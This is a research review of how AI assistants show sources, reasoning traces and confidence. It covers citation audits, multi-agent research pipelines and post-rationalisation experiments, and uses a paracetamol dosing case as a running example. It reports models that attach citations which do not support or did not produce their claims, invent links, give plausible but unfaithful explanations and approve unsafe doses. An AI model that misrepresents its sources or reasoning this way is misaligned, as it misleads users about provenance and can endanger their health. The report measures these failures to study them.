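# How AI assistants show their sources, reasoning and uncertainty

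## What an assistant can show besides its answer

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, are computer programs that reply to questions and requests in ordinary language. Alongside the reply, they can now show links to web pages, some account of how the system reached its answer, or a remark on how certain the answer is. Researchers usually discuss these displays as part of transparency, which also includes training data, audits and privacy policies. A narrower question is whether a display helps readers accept good answers and reject bad ones.

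Health questions are a fair test because people ask so many of them. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Many such questions are about medicines. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and asked eight language models each question five times.

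One Reddit question was about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, which GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrongly approved. The UK National Health Service page *Paracetamol for adults* gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Two doses of 2,000 mg add up to the daily limit of eight tablets, but each is double the most an adult should take at one time. GPT-5.6-terra, the most recent of the eight models, still approved 14.9% of the doses it should have refused. It was right on 54.8% of all questions, though many of its errors were answers of "not enough information" about doses that broke the rules.

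### Where the text comes from

Every assistant of this kind runs on a language model. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) explains that such a model computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text before it. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model on a vast quantity of writing and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its replies. They don't write individual rules for topics such as painkillers. The model does billions of computations for every word, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these as "inscrutable" to the model's own developers.

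An answer such as "yes, that is within the limit" gives no source or reasons. Developers have to add a step to get either.

Assistants usually provide sources through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and places them in the model's input before the model writes. Answer engines such as Perplexity work this way, searching the web or a document store and writing an answer with links to what they found. The model still predicts one token after another, but the retrieved documents are now part of the text it continues. Kousar and colleagues tested roughly what retrieval achieves when it works well by putting a sheet of dosing facts into the prompt. Accuracy rose for all eight models (for GPT-5.6-terra, from 54.8% to only 67.0%), but six of them became worse at noticing when a question lacked essential information, such as the time of the last dose.

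To show an assistant's reasoning, developers have turned to reasoning models, which they train to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the answer. The model generates this trace token by token, as it does all its text, and then writes its answer with the trace in its context.

### One wrong answer and what might surround it

Suppose an assistant gives the wrong answer about the 2,000 mg doses and shows everything else it can. The wording in the table is invented, but the forms are familiar.

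| Display | What the user might see | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | A link to the NHS page after "The adult maximum is 4,000 mg in 24 hours" | The page backs this sentence |
| Reasoning trace | "Twice 2,000 is 4,000. The limit is 4,000. So this is allowed." | The model went through these steps on its way to the answer |
| Reasoning summary | "Compared the dose with the daily maximum" | The trace contained these steps, in short |
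| Post-hoc explanation | "This is safe because your total stays within the recommended limit" | These are good grounds for the answer |
| Stated confidence | "I am 90% sure" | Answers given with this confidence are right about nine times in ten |

The answer is wrong, and the linked page contains the line that refutes it, even though the link is genuine and the sentence beside it is correct (eight 500 mg tablets make 4,000 mg). A link may also open a sound page that doesn't apply to the reader's case. Kousar and colleagues report that the American label for Tylenol Extra Strength sets the limit at 3,000 mg in 24 hours, so readers in the United States and Britain need different pages.

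A link can suggest both support and provenance, which people easily confuse. Support means that the source's content backs a statement, whatever led the model to make it. Provenance means that the source caused the model to make the statement. If a model stated the 4,000 mg figure from its training and attached the NHS page afterwards, the page could support the figure but would not be its provenance. An answer can also seem sourced when it gives the reader nothing to open, through words such as "according to official guidance". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that 31.9% of the checkable answers in two large collections of real conversations used language invoking some outside authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address.

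The items in the middle three rows of the table can look much alike on screen, but they are produced differently. The trace is what the model wrote before answering. A summary is a shorter text that a model writes from the trace, and it is what users of the big commercial systems generally see. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what seems to be a summarised version. OpenAI has kept the full trace from users since o1, its first reasoning model. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, to justify or account for it, and may come from a different model.

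Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model states in its own text, as a number or in words. It is informative only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In the dosing study, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the average rating differed only modestly between right and wrong answers.

### Three readers

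Users, developers and outside auditors need different things from these displays. A developer wants to find out why the model keeps approving double doses, and can compare thousands of traces to do it. An auditor or regulator wants to know whether the company's product is safe enough and whom to hold to account. A user with a headache has only one answer to go on. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024), a qualitative study of 71 people, recommends settling who needs the information, what they need and why before designing anything. A trace that helps a developer may do nothing for the user, so evidence that a display works for one kind of reader does not show that it works for another.

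*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users, 94 builders of AI systems and 56 policymakers. For a low-stakes information task, each group most often chose sources, explanations and confidence as the useful features, though 72% of users chose sources, compared with 48% of builders. Only 28% of users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The gap between what users wanted and what they had was widest for confidence indicators, which users rated as highly important but comparatively few said their own tool had. The survey measured what people want, which may differ from what helps them, and its percentages are rough because the researchers recruited most users and builders through an online panel and most policymakers through personal contacts.

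### Trust, reliance, and two ways for an explanation to be good

Wanting a display, liking it and trusting the system behind it are all attitudes. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows the human-factors researchers Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude: the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose by it. Reliance is behaviour that follows from the system's advice. Someone who says he would never trust a chatbot with his health, but takes four tablets because the chatbot approved, has relied on it completely despite having little trust in it. In one earlier experiment cited in the paper, people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

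A survey of attitudes cannot show whether a display works. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but they might well report the same if a third of it were wrong. A better measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. It found only 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and their methods differed.

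Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model did. For example, a model might refuse the 2,000 mg dose because the question contains the word "liver", but explain that a single dose must not exceed 1,000 mg. That explanation is plausible and medically correct, but it is not faithful, because the dose limit did not cause the refusal. Without the word "liver" in the question, the model might approve the dose.

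In the dosing study, for example, Kousar and colleagues attributed GPT-4o-mini's mistake to its having checked only the daily total. They presumably took this from the short explanation that each model had to give with its verdict, but nothing in the study establishes that the explanation was faithful. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, and different proxies can give different results. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models makes their explanations of themselves plausible by default.

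Some of the literature also uses "faithfulness" to mean an output's fidelity to the user's input, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as a common source of confusion. Here it always means fidelity to what produced the answer.

### The argument for showing these things

People who favour such displays seldom spell out why they should work. Written out, the case has four premises and a conclusion.

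1. What the assistant displays is true, either of the answer or of how the answer came about.
2. Users understand it as meant.
3. Understanding it lets them tell right answers from wrong ones.
4. In ordinary use, they look at it.

Therefore, displaying it makes people and AI more accurate together than they would be without it.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold, which is why evidence for one of them says little about the rest.

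A display can be useful even when it misrepresents how a model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words on which a model based its output. It actually highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Every highlight is false, yet users do better with the tool because the sensible-looking highlights happen to appear with correct outputs. The tool is useful only as long as that coincidence continues.

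The second fails when users mistake a true display for something else, such as when they think a link that backs one sentence backs the whole answer. Palod and colleagues found a case of this with explanations in a small study, with 25 people in each condition. They asked participants whether what they had seen helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Responses were favourable 83.0% of the time for post-hoc arguments, which a different model had written to defend the answer, and 56.5% of the time for the model's actual reasoning traces.

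The third fails when a user correctly understands an accurate display but still can't use it to judge the answer. For example, a trace may show that the model compared 4,000 mg with the daily maximum. A user who doesn't already know that single doses also have a limit would see no reason to object.

The fourth fails when the user never opens a link that would have settled the matter in ten seconds. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges where there was something to check. Their records don't include clicks, so they don't show whether users checked an answer without saying so.

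A display can make users' judgements more accurate overall without making users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a user with no display accepts 70% of the answers whatever their quality. The user accepts 42 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, which makes 54 correct judgements. Now suppose a display is merely persuasive and raises acceptance to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. The user accepts 54 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, which makes 58 correct judgements, but also accepts 36 wrong answers instead of 28. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that going along with an accurate system improves results without being appropriate reliance. With medicine doses, the eight extra mistakes may do more harm than the twelve extra right answers do good, so an experiment has to count the acceptance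 of right and wrong answers separately.

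## Whether a cited source supports the claim

Since early 2023, researchers have checked whether the pages that AI assistants link to support the sentences beside the links. The failure rates they report range from under 15% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they asked the systems to do and what they counted as a failure.

### How an answer engine produces a cited answer

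Perplexity, ChatGPT's search mode and similar products all rely on retrieval-augmented generation. They differ in the details, but retrieval usually involves rewriting the question, searching, and ranking what the search returns. The paracetamol question can serve as an example again: may an adult take 2,000 mg at once, twice a day? (The intermediate results below are invented.)

A language model first turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "paracetamol maximum daily dose adult". This query omits the user's words "at once", so the search may return nothing about single doses. A query can also reflect the user's beliefs. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested several assistants on 100 debunked claims, phrased sometimes as a fact-checker would and sometimes as a believer would. Low-credibility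 sites made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's rated sources with the fact-checker's phrasing and 2.7% with the believer's, though the margins of error overlap, and Perplexity's share barely changed.

A search engine then looks for pages that match the query. It can return only what is in its index, which may hold an old version of a page, a copy of it, or nothing. Publishers can ask AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away, but copies of their articles often remain available elsewhere. In a test for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler. For the dosing question, a reader in Britain might get the American Tylenol label with its lower daily limit.

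Many systems then split the pages into short passages, rank them by how close they are in meaning to the query, and keep only the closest, because whole pages would take up too much of the model's input. They might keep the passage about eight tablets in 24 hours but drop the line about one or two tablets at a time. The model would then receive text from a sound source without the sentence that answers the question.

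The selected passages go into the model's input, usually numbered. The model may merge facts from different passages or add something it learned in training. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this stored knowledge makes it hard to ensure that an answer is based only on the retrieved documents.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the citation numbers, and the interface turns the numbers into links. The model predicts the "1" after a sentence the same way it predicts the words in the sentence. Unless developers add a separate check, nothing tests whether passage 1 supports that sentence. Some systems write the text first and look for matching sources afterwards, so a cited source can support a claim without being where the claim came from.

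### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that most later audits use in some form. Citation recall is the share of statements in an answer that are fully supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An engine that cited a huge number of pages indiscriminately after every sentence could have high recall, but its precision would be very low because most of the citations would be irrelevant.

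Liu and colleagues counted a page as supporting a statement if an ordinary reader would agree with "according to this page", followed by the statement. They wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

The table shows both measures for an invented five-sentence answer that links to the NHS page on paracetamol, the Tylenol Extra Strength label and a page about ibuprofen.

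| Sentence | Linked pages | Support from each page | Sentence fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time." | NHS | Full | Yes |
| "They should wait at least four hours between doses." | NHS; ibuprofen page | Full; none | Yes |
| "The daily limit is eight 500 mg tablets in Britain and 3,000 mg for Tylenol Extra Strength in the United States." | NHS; Tylenol label | Partial; partial | Yes, by the two together |
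| "Two doses of 2,000 mg a day are therefore safe." | NHS | None | No |
| "Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen." | No link | – | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%.

When calculating citation precision, Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if all the citations for a sentence together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. Both links after the sentence on daily limits meet this condition. Two of the other four citations give full support, so citation precision is (2 + 2)/6, or 67%.

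The sentence about 2,000 mg doses could hurt somebody, and the one about acetaminophen is true and harmless, but both lower recall equally. Deleting the link after the dangerous sentence would raise precision to 4/5, or 80%, without making the answer safer. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they measured whether readers could check a statement against its source, not whether the statement is true.

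Their audit covered four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in February and March 2023. They drew 1,450 queries from old Google searches, Reddit, how-to articles, debate topics and the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Perplexity had the highest recall, at 68.7%, with a precision of 72.7%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, with a recall of 58.7%. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, mostly because it seldom cited anything, and its precision was 63.6%.

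Bing Chat copied or closely paraphrased its sources more than the other engines did, which helps explain its high precision, since a source nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. But an answer with high precision can still miss the question. When Liu and colleagues asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced accurate statements about biological evolution. Across the four engines, those with higher precision tended to get lower ratings for helpfulness (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four data points).

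### Four ways for a citation to fail

A single score hides differences that matter to a reader who clicks a citation. The link may be dead or open the wrong page. The right page may not contain the claim, or it may contain the claim but be a poor source for it.

Dead links were common in some products in early 2025. In a Tow Center test published that March, researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from the same 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers cited invented or broken addresses. The problem was much rarer in the other tools.

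Invented web addresses can damage the publisher as well as mislead the reader. In June 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found assistants giving plausible links to pages on its site that had never existed, and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed its coverage of a contentious subject. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) includes this example. For that study, the EBU, the BBC and other public broadcasters, 22 in all, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 18 countries.

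A working link can lead to the wrong page. In the Tow Center's test, DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts. Broadcasters in the EBU study described milder cases. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly wrote "according to CBC News" but linked to five sources, none of them CBC.

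The most common fault in recent systems is harder to notice, because the link works and the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models in their own research agent. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. GPT-5.4 scored 100% for working links, 93.7% for relevance and 47.7% for factual support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score for factual support, at 76.8%. Excluding three open-source models that often failed to produce a cited report, every model had over 94% working links and over 80% relevant pages, but factual support ranged from 39% to 77%.

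Seeing that one of these links was on the right topic would have told a reader little about whether it contained the claim. The EBU study gives examples from products in public use. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the *Tagesschau* page it cited did not. ChatGPT gave Swiss journalists a detailed breakdown of China's exports, but many of the numbers were in neither of the two sources it cited, and the journalists found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were right. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations".

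An answer can score full marks for citation recall and precision while citing a poor source, because both measure only whether the page backs the claim. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also rated the sources, using a list of about 8,000 news sites from Media Bias/Fact Check and their own rules for government, academic and social media sites. They tested ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and with GPT-5), Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat on their debunked claims, which covered health, climate, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters.

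Perplexity had the highest share of credible sources, at 86.3% of those with a rating, compared with 80.0% for Qwen Chat, 75.2% for GPT-4o and 71.4% for GPT-5. Low-credibility sources were rare, at 0.7% for Perplexity and about 2% for the two OpenAI models. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, which further increased the chance that a GPT-5 user would encounter a bad one. About 15% of GPT-5 conversations contained at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% of Perplexity's. Across all the assistants, the answers about Ukraine cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

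A source can also be unsuitable for a particular purpose. Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence of why people hate Tesla, and Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. A list that rates whole websites would not flag the column, because it came from Radio France, a respectable broadcaster.

### Why the audits disagree

Perplexity appears in five of these audits, which makes it a convenient test of how far the method determines the result.

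| Audit | Task for Perplexity | What the judges assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answer 1,450 varied queries | People judged each sentence and citation | 68.7% of sentences fully supported; 72.7% of citations gave support |
| CJR | Identify 200 news articles from excerpts | Researchers checked article, publisher and address | 37% of answers wrong |
| EBU | Answer 30 news questions, preferring a named broadcaster | Journalists rated whole answers | 15% had a significant sourcing problem |
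| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Answer 303 debate and expert questions in deep research mode | A language model judged each citation | 58.0% of citations gave support |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Respond to 100 debunked claims | A language model judged each factual statement | 86.0% of statements supported |

The product changed between 2023 and 2025, but the tasks in the table differ too much to show a trend. The Tow Center's figure is the one most often misread. The eight tools it tested gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries overall, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Each tool had to identify an article from a passage of its text, a task the researchers chose because a Google search did it easily, returning the original in the first three results every time. A tool could do badly at this and still cite good pages for medical claims. The test does show that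 many tools named a wrong source when they could not find the right one, though the researchers note that they ran each query only once.

Recall was also lower for harder questions within a single audit. Liu and colleagues found an average recall of 63.4% for old Google queries with short answers on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which no web page readily answers.

The failure rate depends heavily on whether auditors judge individual statements or whole answers. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements and each has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The failure rate would be 3% if auditors judged each statement, but 46% if they failed any answer with an unsupported statement, because 0.97 to the power of 20 is about 0.54. The EBU's journalists judged whole answers but less strictly, rating the sourcing of each as having no issues, some issues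 or significant issues. They found significant issues in 31% of the 2,709 answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

The EBU figures also depend on an unusual prompt, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This request may have encouraged Gemini to name a broadcaster without linking to it. Gemini did this or something similar in 54% of its answers. People who ask about the news without such a request might see this less often.

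Studies also differ in how they treat a sentence that has no link. Liu and colleagues count it as unsupported. Vykopal and colleagues compare it with every source cited anywhere in the answer, which is lenient. Under this rule, the Tylenol label would support the sentence about acetaminophen in the invented answer above, and recall would rise from 60% to 80%. Onweller and colleagues assume that a link at the end of a passage covers all the unlinked sentences before it, so a link meant for one sentence may have to support three. They also score a citation as a failure when the judge is uncertain. These choices probably account for part of the gap between Vykopal and colleagues' 74% to 86% and Onweller and colleagues' 39% to 77%, though the systems and questions differed too.

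Most recent audits use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed around 80,000 judgements of whether a page backed a statement. On 100 cases, their model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, which they call moderate. Vykopal and colleagues gave their judge only the five 500-character passages that seemed closest to the statement, so it could miss support elsewhere on the page. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but give no figure for its agreement with people. Human annotators don't always agree with each other either. In Liu and colleagues' audit, pairs of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

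Differences of a few points between assistants therefore mean little. Individual figures in *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, need particular care. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in the text. It also reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research answers had no support in any listed source, although 58.0% of the citations were accurate. These two figures can both be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant to the question.

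### When the system searches for longer

Deep research modes, which Perplexity, OpenAI, Google and others offer, search many times and write a long report from the results. Onweller and colleagues tested how more searching affects citations by letting two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions) before answering. With more calls, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92% throughout.

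The average fall was 42 percentage points, though the abstract can be read as describing a relative drop. GPT-5.4 fell by more than half that much between 2 and 10 calls, which is still a small number of searches. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. Alternatively, longer searches may have led to longer reports with more sentences relying on each link, which the rule about unlinked sentences would penalise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only two models in one purpose-built agent.

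*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate steps of three leading open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. It uses open-source systems because commercial products don't expose these steps. In systems like these, several agents (copies of a language model with different jobs) pass text along a chain. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Claims and citations can both change along the way.

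Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what that agent had received, and sorted its errors into four types:

- Hallucination: the agent's input does not fully back the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input backs the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation and the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs and lost others.

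They then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back to the agent where the fault began. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the orchestrator, even though it had a lower error rate per sentence (30.9%) than the researcher (70.8%). Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report.

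Systems with similar recall scores can have different problems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the faults in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. Multiplying these shares by each system's failure rate suggests, very roughly, that 13 of every 100 sentences in AI-Q's reports were not supported by its input, compared with 8 for MS-Agent. By this estimate, MS-Agent invented less than AI-Q, even though its recall was half as high. Many of MS-Agent's faults were clerical, and some of its reports cited the internal numbers of its own notes instead of web pages. The same estimate for TrajectoryKit is about 88 unsupported sentences in every 100. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the most likely reason is that TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators,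 but they did not test this by swapping models.

These rates also depend on a model's judgments, which matched the human annotators' final verdicts on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

The agents that worked from one document at a time did best. When AI-Q's searcher copied extracts from single pages, 3.8% of them had lost context they needed, but when it summarised several pages together, 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake. This fits Onweller and colleagues' suggestion that facts become separated from their citations when agents combine sources.

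Based on this finding, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, the extracts raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The instruction raised them to 69.6% and 91.0%. Ratings of the reports' quality barely changed. The gains in recall are promising but not conclusive, because they are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about four points.

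### What later systems have improved

Dead links have become a minor problem in the strongest systems. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 produced one failed link in 2,159. The Tow Center tested Grok 3 and Gemini as consumer products on a different task, but the gap between the two sets of results is too large for those differences to explain fully.

The best evidence of general progress comes from the BBC, which has assessed the same four assistants twice. It found significant problems in 51% of answers in its first study, published in February 2025, and in 37% of answers in its share of the EBU study, which were generated a few months later. These figures cover accuracy, context and tone as well as sourcing, and the second round switched to the assistants' free versions. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the whole EBU study.

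A system that spends more effort on an answer can cite better, though the evidence is mixed. *DeepTRACE* found that 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, and that only 12.5% of the relevant statements in the deep research reports were unsupported. The deep research modes of Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini did much worse on both measures. Vykopal and colleagues found that 85.8% of GPT-5's rated sources were credible when it used its "thinking" mode and 69.8% when it did not. The mode switched on automatically, in 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may also have differed from the rest.

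Newer models do not reliably make better-supported claims. In Onweller and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for factual support, down from 76.8% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, down from 58.8% for GPT-5.2. All four ran in the same agent on the same questions, so differences between audits cannot explain the lower scores.

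## Whether the cited source is where the claim came from

A link can pass every support check in those audits and still mislead readers about where the assistant got its claim. Suppose two assistants both give 4,000 mg as the daily limit for paracetamol and link to the NHS page. One took the figure from the page, while the other produced it from its training (researchers call this parametric memory) and then found a page that matched.

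A reader who opens the link seems to lose nothing in the second case. The page supports the answer and has the NHS's authority, however the model produced the answer. Similarly, a pharmacist who has known the limit for twenty years may look up a reference only when somebody asks for one. On this view, a user needs only a source that supports the claim.

Knowing where a claim came from helps readers predict how the assistant will fail when the page and its memory disagree. If the NHS lowered the limit from 4,000 mg to 3,000 mg, an assistant that took its answer from the page would change it once its search returned the new version. An assistant that answered from memory and then found a source might go on saying 4,000 mg, with a link to the revised page or to an old copy that still gave the old figure.

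Checking whether the cited page supports the answer would catch the first error, because the revised page would contradict the answer, but only if somebody read the page. A reader who doesn't open the link takes it as a sign that the answer came from a current source, but only the first assistant's link is such a sign. Checking support would not catch the second error, because an assistant that looks for a page to match its claim can often find one, even if most pages say otherwise.

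A claim can also come from a source that doesn't support it. The invented answer in the previous section concluded from the NHS daily limit that two 2,000 mg doses were safe. The NHS page may well have led the model to that conclusion, but it doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a search for supporting sources would find nothing in such a case, while a search for causes would lead to the line the model misread.

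### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, an assistant correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell which happened by reading it.

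Wallat and colleagues regard citations as unfaithful by design when a system adds them after writing the answer, though a link may happen to point to a page the model used. Citations that the model writes along with the text may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the inner workings of an 8-billion-parameter model that cites this way (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that the study found the model chose citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with producing the answer.

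Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by running Cohere's Command R+, a model built for cited answers, on real search questions with five retrieved passages each. They took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, pasted them into a different document and ran the question again. They counted it as post-rationalisation if the model now cited the doctored document for those words. This happened in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

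The 57% figure comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour in one model, and it covers only the answers in which the original words reappeared, about two thirds of them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They counted every answer and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same document without the planted words. When the doctored passage was relevant but previously uncited, the citation moved to it in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web questions.

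In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

This shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken it from the Ledger article both times and mislabelled the source. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the words were in the doctored passage, so a model told to cite its passages might be following that instruction. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies.

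They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was three percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points. The result is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited. However, the agents worked from fixed passages in this test instead of searching as they normally would.

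### Changing the fact on the page

A more direct test is to change the source's text and see whether the claim changes too. Abbas and colleagues took questions whose answers contained a number, usually a year, replaced that number throughout the retrieved passages, and asked again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

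When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. The answer is wrong, but its citation correctly shows where the year came from. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but it cited two of those passages, where a reader would find a different date.

Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model and 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four models that cited regularly gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a missing citation doesn't indicate that a claim came from memory.

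These percentages depend on how far the researchers moved the number. Moving a year by two to five years gave 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and moving it by more than a century gave 16.3%. Ignoring an impossible date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably closer to what matters in practice. At the standard distance, an early version of the test gave 18.7% for this model because the researchers had left the true year visible in some passage titles. The final version gave 8.2%.

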